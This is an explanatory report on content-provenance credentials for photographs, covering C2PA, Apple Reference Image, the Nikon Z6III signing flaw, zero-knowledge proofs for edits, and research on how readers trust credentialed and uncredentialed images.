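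Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Human-made" might counter the implied authenticity effect, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines, but they did not test one. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the "TRUE" stamps covered three quarters of the true headlines, and participants knew how thorough the fact-checking had been. If only 5% of real photographs carried a mark, its absence would hardly change what readers should conclude. Second, a "Human-made" label on the miscaptioned flood photograph would be accurate, so it could make the caption even more believable.

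### What survey feeds cannot show

None of these experiments took place on a real platform. Pennycook and colleagues complained that Facebook released little of its data and made it very difficult for academics to run studies there. A platform could test for an implied authenticity effect by showing AI labels to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half shares unlabelled posts that fact-checkers later find to be false.

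Surveys make people judge every post, and that alone may change how they use labels. In a real feed, hardly anyone stops to ask whether the event in each post took place. People who ignore labels can't draw conclusions from a missing one, so the effect on trust in unlabelled posts could be smaller than in the experiments. It could also be larger, because people in a hurry may rely more on simple cues.

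The posts were also unusual. In both image surveys with published figures, half of the images were AI-generated, compared with the 20% assumed in the examples here. The researchers blurred account names and left out likes and comments so that reputation and popularity would not affect the answers. In a real feed, the newspaper's name above the flood photograph would probably matter more to many readers than the absence of a label.

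Each participant saw between 10 and 32 items in a single sitting, and a one-off survey cannot detect how regular users' trust in unlabelled items changes with experience. People who keep recognising unlabelled AI images might stop trusting unlabelled pictures, while people who never recognise them might trust such pictures more over time.

Most of the results concern belief, and there is less evidence on sharing. In the 2017 headline study, the effects on willingness to share were too small to be statistically significant. They were much larger in 2019, when the researchers used a bolder stamp and did not ask people to judge accuracy first. The German study did not ask about sharing. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also the ones that Twitter users share most. That supports using surveys to predict which headlines will spread, but it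 does not show that a label would change what people post as much as it changes their survey answers.

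## How a camera or publisher certifies a recording

The camera can add an authenticity credential to the newspaper's photograph of the flooded high street when it takes the picture, a method called signed capture, or the newspaper can add one before publication.

### Signed capture step by step

A camera that signs its recordings contains a chip that generates a private key and a matching public key, usually in the factory. The chip never releases the private key, so nobody can copy it and sign pictures on another device. A certificate authority issues a certificate for the public key. Some cameras receive their certificate later, when the owner registers for an online service.

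When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the picture, and the chip signs the hash together with details such as the focal length. The signature can reveal only changes made after signing. If malicious software replaces the picture on its way from the sensor to the chip, the chip will sign the replacement and the signature will still be valid.

The time of capture needs separate protection because a camera's owner can set its clock to any date. An outside time service can establish the earliest and latest times at which the camera could have signed the picture. Before the exposure, the service sends the camera a signed token containing the current time. If the camera includes the token in the data it signs, it must have signed the picture after the service issued the token. After the exposure, the camera sends the service a hash of the signed file, and the service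 signs the hash together with the new time, which shows that the file existed by then. If the token is dated 14:00 and the later record is dated 14:09, the camera signed the flood photograph between those times.

The reader's software then makes the checks described earlier and finally looks for the certificate authority on a trust list. C2PA's official list comes from a conformance programme it launched in 2025. Young and colleagues explain that the programme tests cameras, editing programs, checking tools and certificate authorities against the standard, and lists only those that pass. It also sets rules for issuing and revoking certificates.

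If somebody steals a signing key or tricks a camera into signing fakes, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate. It publishes a notice that the certificate is no longer valid, which protects readers only if their software checks for such notices. Revocation can also discredit genuine photographs signed with the same certificate, unless a trusted timestamp shows that the camera signed them before the attack.

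### Why ordinary devices are not secure enough

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot provide high-confidence provenance. On most computers, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop a replaced or modified program from using it. The owner could have the chip sign the fake flood picture as a camera recording, and the signature would be valid.

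They consider signing on a company's servers much safer, partly because the administrators there want the service to work honestly. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it has an interest in this view. Still, a person faking a flood picture controls their own laptop but not an AI company's servers. Credentials for authentic content are therefore harder to secure than marks on AI-generated content, because a photograph starts on a device whose owner may want to deceive, while an AI image usually starts on a company's server.

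The proposed remedy is to run the program that writes and signs the manifest inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the device cannot tamper with. The designers would also have to protect the connection from the sensor to the enclave, because an enclave that receives a false picture will sign it.

Phones are closer than personal computers to being able to certify recordings securely. Android and iOS keep apps separate and can detect whether the owner has disabled the system's protections. They also offer attestation, in which the phone produces a signed report that the expected program is running unmodified. Personal computers give their owners so much control that developers would have to redesign most programs for this purpose. The expensive cameras that news photographers use are more likely than cheap compacts to contain a secure chip.

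Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard uses security levels to account for these differences. A signing certificate now reflects how well the device or program protects the signing process, so software can distinguish a phone with strong hardware protection from a program on an ordinary laptop. In January 2026, Young and colleagues noted that C2PA had not yet issued guidance on how to show the levels to readers. One platform might display them while another hides all low-level credentials, which would probably confuse people who use both. Young and colleagues also expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat even the best implementations.

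### Apple Reference Image

Apple moved the first signature into the camera sensor with Apple Reference Image, released in September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. According to Apple's technical paper on the system (Apple, 2026), a single signature from either the sensor or the phone would not be enough. If only the sensor signs its raw data, nobody can view the signed data as a normal picture, because each point on the sensor records only one colour and software has to work out the others. If only the phone signs the finished picture, an attacker can insert false pixels on the way from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it.

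Apple therefore splits the process in two. The phone makes a signed "digital negative", and Apple's servers develop it into a viewable picture.

To make a negative, the photographer turns the feature on in the settings and selects Reference mode in the Camera app. The sensor restarts in a mode that prevents its own firmware from changing the pixels, and it signs the raw data immediately after capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that each sensor generates its own key on the factory line and that Apple certifies only the public half.

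The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom setting. A factory record links the chip's key to the sensor's key, so Apple's servers can confirm that both signatures came from the same phone.

When the phone has a connection, it fetches a new time token every 15 minutes on average, and it requests another after taking a photograph. If the phone had no connection from nine in the morning until six in the evening, the tokens would place a photograph taken during that time within a window of about nine hours. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Apple Reference Image»* that if Apple cannot verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest possible date, because the feature did not exist before then.

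The negative stays on the phone until the photographer decides to develop it. The phone then uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data. According to Rechsteiner, the servers do the following:

1. They verify the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone.
2. A neural network scores whether the data have the physical characteristics of real sensor output.
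3. The servers fill in the missing colours, adjust the tones and compress the picture as a JPEG.
4. Apple's signing service signs the result, using both a conventional method and one designed to withstand quantum computers.

Outside experts can inspect the software that develops the picture to check that it does not alter the scene. Apple keeps the workings of the neural network private, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing them would help forgers.

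The finished reference image sits beside the ordinary photograph in the Photos app. If the photographer uses an AI tool to erase a rescue boat from the ordinary flood photograph, the boat remains in the reference image, and anyone comparing the two can see the change. Apple supplies an unedited picture for comparison instead of recording a history of edits, as C2PA does.

### Anonymity and revocation in Apple's system

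Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, with no name or certificate belonging to the photographer. Apple says it wanted to protect photographers in places such as conflict zones (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Apple's Verified Photography System*). Schneier writes that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone. This appears to be a mistake, because one of Apple's core requirements is that an outside observer should not be able to tell whether any two images came from the same device.

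Apple keeps a private record linking each picture's identifier to a sensor, because it needs one for revocation. The record contains no image data, but a photographer's anonymity depends partly on Apple keeping it secret. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers criticised the anonymity guarantee for depending on Apple's cloud.

A photographer who shares a negative without developing it has less privacy. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes Apple's warning that such a file may reveal the phone's serial number. It may also contain the full frame, including anything the photographer zoomed in to leave out.

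*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's admission that "no security system is perfect". Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. Gregory explains that Apple can revoke all of a sensor's pictures if a series of pictures drifts too far from what Apple's sensors should physically produce. Readers' devices store the list of revoked pictures and check it locally, so Apple does not learn which pictures people are viewing.

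Revoking all of a sensor's output limits the damage from a compromised phone, but it also invalidates genuine pictures. Another commenter on Schneier's post worried that somebody might compromise a journalist's phone to invalidate all the evidence on it.

Gregory calls this the most reliable approach to capture so far. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, has argued for such a feature for more than a decade, and Apple briefed Gregory before the launch. Gregory seems right about the link between the sensor and the finished picture, which Apple protects more thoroughly than the C2PA systems it criticises do.

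### Pixel phones, professional cameras and publishers

Google's Pixel 10 and cameras from Leica, Sony and Nikon use C2PA. On the Pixel, the camera app signs the JPEG after the phone's software has processed the sensor data. Google said in 2025 that the app adds a credential to every JPEG photograph by default and had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security level that C2PA's conformance programme then defined.

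Some implementations of C2PA can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which Apple objects to, but the standard does not require such a link. The Pixel, for example, uses a new key and certificate for each picture, so nobody can compare certificates to find out whether two pictures came from the same phone.

Apple's stronger objection is that C2PA systems sign too late. Google relies on attestation to show that the camera app and operating system are intact. An attacker who got past that protection could replace the picture before the app signed it, and the reader would still see a valid credential. But the Pixel signs ordinary snapshots without the photographer having to plan ahead, which matters because a witness who sees the river break its banks is unlikely to select a special camera mode.

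A publisher can certify a picture taken on any device. Suppose a resident sends the newspaper a photograph of the flood from an old phone. The picture desk interviews the resident, compares the buildings with other photographs of the street, and signs the file on the newspaper's server. C2PA lets a signer add a manifest after a picture is taken, with the signer's own statements about where the file came from.

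The newspaper's server is easier to protect than a phone, and many readers will recognise the name on the certificate. But the signature shows only that the newspaper vouched for the file. If a forger fooled the picture desk, the fake would carry a valid credential. When the camera has also signed the picture, the newspaper can keep the camera's manifest and add its own, so readers have evidence from both.

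The table compares the systems:

| System | What the first signature covers | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Reference Image | Raw sensor data | Photographer turns it on and selects a mode | Few devices can make or show the images |
| Pixel 10 | Finished JPEG | On by default | Relies on the phone's software before signing |
| Nikon Z6III | Finished picture | Owner registers and installs a certificate | Signed fakes in 2025 |
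| Publisher | File chosen for publication | Publisher decides | Relies on the publisher's own checks |

### The Nikon Z6III failure

The Nikon Z6III shows how hard it is to contain a failure once cameras are in use. In August 2025, a firmware update made it Nikon's first product to support signing. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness.

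Within weeks, Adam Horshack, a long-time contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, made a Z6III sign a picture that did not come from a signed capture. He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges a new shot with a picture already on the memory card. The camera's software used the private key to sign the merged picture without establishing where the older part had come from, so Horshack did not need to steal the key or break the signature method.

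The original experiment used a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later experiment that produced an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image, with a valid Nikon signature. An exact copy lacks the glare and distortion that can reveal a photographed screen.

Nikon suspended the service. In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, the company said only that it had confirmed "an issue" and was working to resolve it. Nikon later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking only some of them would have been difficult, because any Z6III with a certificate could have signed a fake.

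These measures did not stop the forgeries. The suspension prevented new users from installing certificates, but PetaPixel found that cameras already holding one could keep signing. Nikon's online service deleted the certificate when the owner next connected the camera, so a forger could keep it by leaving the camera disconnected.

Other organisations' online checking tools also continued to accept pictures signed with certificates that Nikon had revoked. C2PA's software already contained code to look for revocations, but the standard checking procedure did not use it, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains.

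Certificates that expire after a few weeks would reduce this problem, because a camera that stayed offline would eventually have no valid certificate. But they could leave an honest photographer unable to sign after a long assignment without internet access. Apple's system avoids part of the problem by building the revocation check into the software that displays the images, though it still relies on readers' devices having an up-to-date revocation list.

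### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, a reader can conclude that a device with a particular key signed this picture and that nobody has altered it since. With a trusted time record, the reader also knows roughly when the device signed it. A publisher's signature instead indicates that the publisher released this version of the file.

Neither conclusion shows whether the scene was staged or the caption is true. A film crew could flood a street set, and a camera would correctly sign the recording. Rechsteiner makes the same point about Apple's system, which proves where a picture came from but not what really happened in front of the lens.

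The easiest way to exploit this gap is to photograph a screen. The person who faked the flood picture could display it on a large, sharp monitor and photograph the monitor with an iPhone in Reference mode. The sensor then records real light from the monitor, both keys are genuine and the time window is correct. The forger has not broken any part of the system, and the reference image accurately shows what was in front of the camera.

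According to InfoQ, developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design. Gregory points out that Apple does not specify in its paper whether its fraud analysis includes a check for photographed screens. Specialist camera apps have included such checks for some time.

Sony tries to solve the problem by measuring depth. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* explains that the camera records depth data from its sensor along with the signature. A checker can use the data to confirm that the camera photographed a three-dimensional scene, such as a street, rather than a flat monitor. At the time of the article, the service was still in beta and covered only still pictures from certain models.

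Depth data should catch a simple photograph of a monitor. But a distant hillside may give a camera almost as little depth information as a flat screen, so a strict test could reject some genuine landscapes. A staged scene would easily pass the test. A camera's signature is therefore stronger evidence that nobody edited the picture afterwards than that the event took place.

### How many photographs carry a credential

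Coverage depends on the device, the photographer and the platform:

coverage = share of photographs taken on devices that can sign × share taken with signing on × share whose credentials survive publication

The first two shares are small for Apple Reference Image because only the main camera on two expensive phones can make the images, and photographers have to choose to use the feature. According to a press release from Apple (2026), the feature was not available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. Owners of the new phones in the EU could not capture reference images at launch, although people there with current Apple software could develop and view them.

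According to Rechsteiner, readers also need a device running iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27 to view a reference image. Apple lets outside developers build viewers, but only for the same three systems. If a newspaper published its flood photograph this way, readers with Android phones or Windows computers could not check the proof themselves.

Professional cameras have restrictions too. Nikon requires owners to register for its online service and warns that signing may not be available in some countries. Among devices that can sign, the Pixel 10 has the highest share of users who do, because it signs by default, but few of the world's phones are Pixels. The California law described earlier makes signing optional for the user, so it may increase the number of devices that can sign more than the number of people who use the feature.

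Signing by default would increase the share of authentic photographs that carry credentials. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the authentic photographs in a feed come from devices that can sign, 20% of their users have turned signing on, and half of the credentials survive publication. Then 1% of the authentic photographs in the feed would carry credentials. If the same devices signed by default, 5% would.

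In the earlier feed of 1,000 pictures, that is the difference between 8 genuine credentials and 40. The same number of forgeries would then be a smaller share of all credentials, so signing by default would make credentials more trustworthy as well as more common.

Signing a recording doesn't help readers if the platform deletes the credential. In The Washington Post's test, all eight platforms removed Content Credentials from an AI-generated video. A platform that strips metadata from every upload will also strip a camera's manifest, so its readers will see no credentials, however many cameras can sign. Young and colleagues urge platforms to preserve manifests and let users download the full record.

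### Keeping a signature valid after an edit

A platform that keeps the manifest may still shrink or compress the photograph, which changes its hash so that it no longer matches the one in the camera's manifest. The reader's software can use a watermark to find a stored copy of the manifest, but Young and colleagues still classify the result as low-confidence if the hashes differ. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was harmless.

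The platform could sign the smaller version itself and refer back to the original manifest, but readers would then have to trust the platform to report its changes honestly. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust. Such a proof is data that lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it.

Suppose the newspaper crops the flood photograph to remove a resident's face at a window. It could publish the original, so that anyone could check the camera's signature and repeat the crop, but that would reveal the face. With a zero-knowledge proof, it publishes only the cropped picture y and a proof of this statement:

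There is a picture x and a signature σ such that σ is the camera's valid signature on x, and applying the stated crop to x gives y.

The newspaper needs x and σ to make the proof, but the reader's software can check it using only y, the camera's public key and the description of the crop.

To make the proof, the newspaper's software turns the signature check and the crop into a long list of equations, which can all hold only if the signature is valid and the software cropped the picture exactly as stated. The proof is a short demonstration that the newspaper knows values that satisfy every equation. If somebody at the newspaper had also painted in deeper water, y would not be the result of cropping x, and producing an acceptable proof would be practically impossible. The same method works for resizing, with equations that describe how the software calculates each new pixel from the old ones.

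Making a proof takes much longer than checking one because the equations have to account for the whole original picture. In 2024 Datta, Chen and Boneh reported results for VerITAS, a system that handles photographs of about 30 megapixels. A proof for a picture signed by a camera took just over 13 minutes to make and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. When the signer had more computing power than a camera, the time fell to just over three minutes and the cost to $0.13. Checking took less than a second in both cases.

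At the higher price, a newspaper that published 200 photographs a day would pay about $108 a day. A platform that resized 100 million pictures of that size would pay $54 million. Most uploads are smaller and costs may have fallen since 2024, but the method currently suits publishers better than large platforms. The newspaper cannot easily do this work for the platform, because it would need to know exactly how the platform would resize and compress each picture.

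The proof also doesn't restrict how the editor crops the image. If the newspaper cropped out the dry end of the high street to make the flood look worse, the proof would still be valid.

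## How people treat a credential, and content that lacks one

Suppose the newspaper's flood photograph reaches readers with its credential intact. They might trust the photograph more because of it, and be more careful with the fake, which has none. Researchers have tested the first effect on news readers. Most of the evidence on the second comes from web browsers, which have shown people a similar mark since the 1990s.

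### Credentials on news photographs

The largest of the experiments with news readers is *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024 the researchers showed 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway six previews of news articles. Three came from an outlet that people in their own country trust highly, such as BBC News, and three from one they trust less, such as The Sun.

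The photographs had either no credential or one of three versions: a Content Credentials logo, a panel with the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described edits and how someone had verified the picture. The table shows how much each version raised ratings on seven-point scales, compared with no credential.

| Shown below the photograph | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images |
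|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Source, date and place | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 |

The full panel raised trust in the outlet by about 8% of the scale's range, and the logo raised it by about 2%. In the US, the logo alone did not raise trust. Much of the gain from the larger panels may come from the details in them rather than the signature, since a date and a place are informative even in an ordinary caption. The experiment did not test this, because no group saw the same details without a credential.

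Participants also had no way to check the details, some of which the researchers had made up because the originals were not public. All the photographs were real, so the experiment could not test whether credentials help people tell real pictures from fakes. A forged credential with a convincing date and place might have raised trust just as much. *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) warns of this kind of false confidence in content marked as genuine.

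Trust rose slightly more for the less trusted outlets, by about an extra 0.16 points with the full panel. That may be more trust than a credential justifies, because a signed photograph does not make the article accurate.

The BBC's research found weaker effects. Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues report in *Media Provenance* that showing credentials had a "primarily neutral impact on trust", although trust in BBC News content rose among people who do not use the BBC. According to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, credentials added little when people already had at least medium trust in an image.

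The BBC's finding that 83% of people trusted media more after seeing its credentials is weak evidence that credentials build trust. The figure comes from 1,200 people who chose to answer three multiple-choice questions (Monday and Strappelli, 2024, *Does provenance build trust?*). People who volunteer feedback on a new feature probably like it more than other readers do.

Trattner and colleagues think their results overstate how much the panels would affect readers in practice, because they displayed the panels prominently. Newsrooms that have tried credentials prefer smaller marks, to avoid clutter.

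### Incomplete and invalid records

Many photographs will reach readers with a damaged provenance record. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested how people react to one in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the US and UK nine posts in a feed that looked like Twitter. Participants rated how much they trusted each picture or video and said whether they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again with an icon on each that opened its C2PA record.

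About half of the participants saw only normal icons. The others saw two posts marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the file without updating the record, and two marked "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these terms, because platforms seldom explain new labels.

The marks reduced trust in accurate news. "Incomplete" lowered trust in one real news article by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, compared with the same article under a normal icon. "Invalid" lowered trust in another by 1.13 points. Those drops are 12% and 28% of the scale's range, while AI labels on text lowered ratings by only 2% to 5% in the experiments described earlier. The figures for the two marks each come from a single article, so the sizes may differ for other news.

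Some suspicion of an invalid record is reasonable, because tampering can be a sign of deception. But an incomplete record may mean only that a picture desk cropped the photograph in old software. Participants seem to have confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with a more condemning label, such as "unreliable source".

Intact records sometimes helped. When a record showed that somebody had combined several images to deceive people, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Trust in posts with normal icons also rose slightly, by 0.08 points, when other posts in the feed had warnings. This resembles the implied truth effect, in which people believe posts without warnings more when other posts have them, except that here the posts without warnings had a normal icon.

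Every post in the second round had an icon, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a missing credential. The "Incomplete" label is a visible warning, but a picture without a credential carries no warning. A few participants said they would not have noticed even the icons if the researchers had not pointed them out beforehand.

Trattner and colleagues have shared data that others could use to test directly whether a missing credential reduces trust. Some of their participants saw credentials on one outlet's photographs and then none on the other's. If these people trusted the second outlet less than participants who saw that outlet first, the missing credential would have reduced trust in it.

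### Labels that say a person made the item

A platform could also label an item "human-made" without a signed record. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), itself labelled as AI-generated, describes a test of such labels by Yang, Liu, He and Chu in Frontiers in Computer Science. Each of the 276 participants saw a product page for a power bank or a perfume, with a picture marked "AI-generated", marked "human-generated" or left unmarked.

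The "AI-generated" mark lowered the perceived authenticity of the power bank page by about half a point (p = 0.049), and the "human-generated" mark had no significant effect. But if the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 46 people saw each version, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the "human-generated" mark. The effect of the "AI-generated" mark was also not significant when the researchers combined the two products (p = 0.144).

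People may also have assumed that a photographer took an unmarked product picture, in which case the "human-generated" mark added no information. A better test would use a news photograph at a time when many fakes are circulating. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less when told that AI had made them. But such experiments usually compare an AI label with a human label, so they do not show what people believe when there is no label.

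In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Both "Made with AI" and "Made by a human" labels drew attention, whether or not they were correct. The researchers argue for labelling human-made content too, but warn that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. In the study by Pennycook and colleagues, "TRUE" stamps made people more willing to share headlines, but those stamps had a stronger basis because fact-checkers had examined the claims.

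### The padlock in web browsers

For years, browsers showed a padlock as a positive mark when a site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to prove that the site controls its web address. A missing padlock was supposed to warn people not to type in a password.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) found that most bank customers still logged in when signs of security were missing. The study asked 67 customers to carry out ordinary online banking tasks. When the researchers removed the signs of HTTPS, none of the customers withheld their passwords. The researchers then removed a picture that each customer had chosen as proof of the bank's identity, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in. A full-page warning stopped many more people than removing either sign had.

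Browsers also used to show a company's name beside the web address if the company had paid for an "extended validation" certificate, for which the issuer checked its legal identity. In a large field experiment, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019, *The Web's Identity Crisis*) removed the name for some Chrome users, and most measures of what people did on the sites stayed the same. Chrome moved the name out of the address bar later that year.

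Web users mostly did not look at the name on a certificate. This is a bad sign for credentials, because the name exposes a forger only if readers look at it.

Google concluded that a browser should warn users about insecure pages instead of marking secure ones. It explained in 2016 that users do not see a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Google therefore introduced the change in stages. In January 2017, Chrome began to show "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 Google extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. It then dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted pages.

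Readers could misread a credential in the way that many people misread the browser padlock, which showed only that the connection to a site was secure. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant. Many people took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy, although nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by then and so had a padlock too. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023.

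### Why photographs are harder to secure than web pages

Chrome could warn users about unencrypted pages because nearly every site could adopt encryption. Free certificates became widely available from 2016, and software could install them automatically. Adding a certificate secured all of a site's pages at once, including those written years earlier. When Google announced in February 2018 that Chrome would warn about all unencrypted pages, more than two thirds of Chrome's traffic on Windows and Android was already encrypted.

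Nobody can go back and sign an old photograph at the moment of capture. A newspaper can sign its archive now, but only to state that it believes the pictures are genuine. Someone with an old phone cannot add a secure chip to it. Even when a photographer does everything right, a platform can strip the credential, whereas a website's connection runs directly to the reader's browser.

In the earlier feed of 1,000 pictures, where 5% of the authentic ones have credentials, a warning on every uncertified picture would appear 960 times, including on 760 authentic pictures. People would soon ignore the warning or distrust nearly everything. Even if 90% of the authentic pictures had credentials, 80 of the 280 warnings would be on authentic pictures.

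A platform could follow Chrome's first step and warn only where a missing credential is suspicious, such as on a picture attributed to a newspaper known to sign nearly all its photographs. That would avoid most false alarms, but it would not help with pictures from strangers.

### Witnesses who cannot certify their pictures

The opposite risk is that people do notice when a credential is missing and distrust every picture without one. WITNESS has warned about this for years, although it also helped develop signed capture. Gregory says WITNESS and its partners began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. The groups wanted witnesses to be able to show that their recordings were real.

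WITNESS's 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* discusses people who cannot use credential tools, or cannot use them safely. Some have old or modified phones. Some have no internet connection for hours or days, so they may not be able to obtain a certificate or a trusted time record. Others could sign their recordings but would be in danger if the authorities traced them. If courts, editors and platforms came to expect credentials, all of these people would find it harder to be believed.

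Readers who reason correctly from average coverage would be especially unfair to these witnesses. In the earlier feed, an uncertified picture has a 71% chance of being synthetic when 90% of authentic pictures carry credentials. Suppose the synthetic share is also 20% in one poor district, but only 10% of authentic pictures there have credentials because most people own old phones. An uncertified picture from that district has only a 22% chance of being synthetic, so a reader who applied the 71% figure would estimate more than three times the real probability.

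Young and colleagues also worry that the public may discredit authentic media that lack credentials. To prevent this, they call for research on how to display credentials and for media literacy efforts.

A publisher can vouch for some of these pictures, as the newspaper could for the resident with the old phone. In a trial that Bevan and colleagues describe, BBC journalists checked pictures and videos from the public by comparing locations, weather and other recordings. The BBC then signed the files with a summary of those checks. But a witness would first have to interest a newsroom, and the BBC notes that such checks take time. A witness's pictures of an event that no large publisher covers would have no credential.

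### What a credential reveals about the photographer

The details that make readers trust a picture can also expose the person who took it. In BBC surveys, people wanted to know the time, date, place and photographer, among other things. In the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, the full panel raised trust in the outlet nearly four times as much as the logo alone. A photographer who has to hide those details can't use the version of the credential that raises trust most.

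A credential may reveal who took a photo even if it leaves out their name. If it shows that someone photographed a police officer at 14:05 from a particular row of houses, the police may be able to identify the photographer just by asking who was at home. A recorded time and place can also link several pictures by the same person. And a government that already prosecutes people for "false news" could require photographers to attach their identity to whatever they publish.

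Credentials can be designed to protect photographers' privacy. C2PA does not require a photographer's name or location, and Apple keeps proof of the image separate from the photographer's identity. A proposed system, *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), would let manufacturers confirm that a genuine camera took a picture without seeing the picture, its location or the exact time of capture. Journalism organisations, fact-checkers and press freedom groups would run its shared record.

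A newspaper could also check a witness's details privately and publish the photograph under its own signature. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper instead of seeing the evidence, and the witness would have to trust it to keep the details safe.

### The liar's dividend

In their work on deepfakes, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally at a Michigan airport. Other photographs and videos of the rally showed that the crowd was real.

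*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 US adults learned about real scandals, and some then read a false denial from the politician involved. These denials raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did.

The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video. That result is reassuring, but it may be out of date because the experiments were run before convincing AI video was widely available. "That video is AI-generated" is a more plausible excuse now.

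Many people already suspect genuine pictures. In an experiment described in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, participants correctly identified 74% of real photographs and took the rest for AI. Pipeline Mag reports that the Nielsen Norman Group, which studies how people use websites, showed 77 US adults versions of a company's home page with real or AI-generated photographs. People who thought a photograph was AI-generated rated the site lower, even when the photograph was real. The group did not say how many people this involved or test whether the difference could be due to chance.

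General warnings can increase suspicion of real content. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, but didn't make them better at spotting fake ones. A campaign that told the public to look for credentials because content without them might be AI-generated could have the same effect.

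### Whether credentials help or hinder a liar

Schiff and colleagues studied two kinds of denial by politicians, one that creates doubt about what is true and one that rallies supporters against opponents who are supposedly spreading lies. A credential could weaken the first kind by showing that a camera recorded the video and nobody has altered it since. It would probably do little against the second, which appeals to loyalty. A politician could also switch to saying that somebody staged the scene or took it out of context, and a credential would not disprove either claim.

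Once credentials exist, a liar can dismiss a picture without one by arguing that a genuine photograph would have it. The strength of this argument depends on coverage. The table uses the feed of 800 authentic and 200 synthetic pictures.

| Coverage of authentic pictures | Authentic pictures with a credential | Authentic pictures without one | Chance that an uncertified picture is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
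| 5% | 40 | 760 | 20.8% |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 720 | 80 | 71.4% |

At 5% coverage, credentials protect few authentic pictures, but a liar who calls one fake gets almost no support from its lack of a credential. At 90%, credentials protect most authentic pictures, and the liar has a strong argument against the 80 that still lack them. High coverage is much better if we only count how many pictures are protected. But those 80 would include many from people who are poor, in danger or far from a newsroom, and some of the most important evidence against powerful people comes from such witnesses.

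Liars can also attack the credentials themselves. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude from an independent security analysis that C2PA's specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. Even if the criticism is fair, a lying politician's lawyer could quote it against a genuine signed video and add that Nikon cameras once signed fakes.

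No participant in these experiments saw a politician deny a picture that had a credential, or point to a missing credential. Any claim about how credentials affect the liar's dividend is therefore still an inference.

### Which mistake people are more likely to make today

The evidence points to the first risk, that most people overlook a missing credential. Bank customers ignored missing security marks even with their own money at stake, and people scrolling through a feed have less reason to look. In the laboratory game described earlier, many players were also too trusting when someone withheld information. None of the experiments on credentials found that people distrust pictures that simply lack one.

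Overlooking a missing credential does little harm while little content carries one, but it means that credentials do little to protect readers from the fake flood picture. Credentials mainly help readers who are looking at a signed photograph and want to know where it came from.

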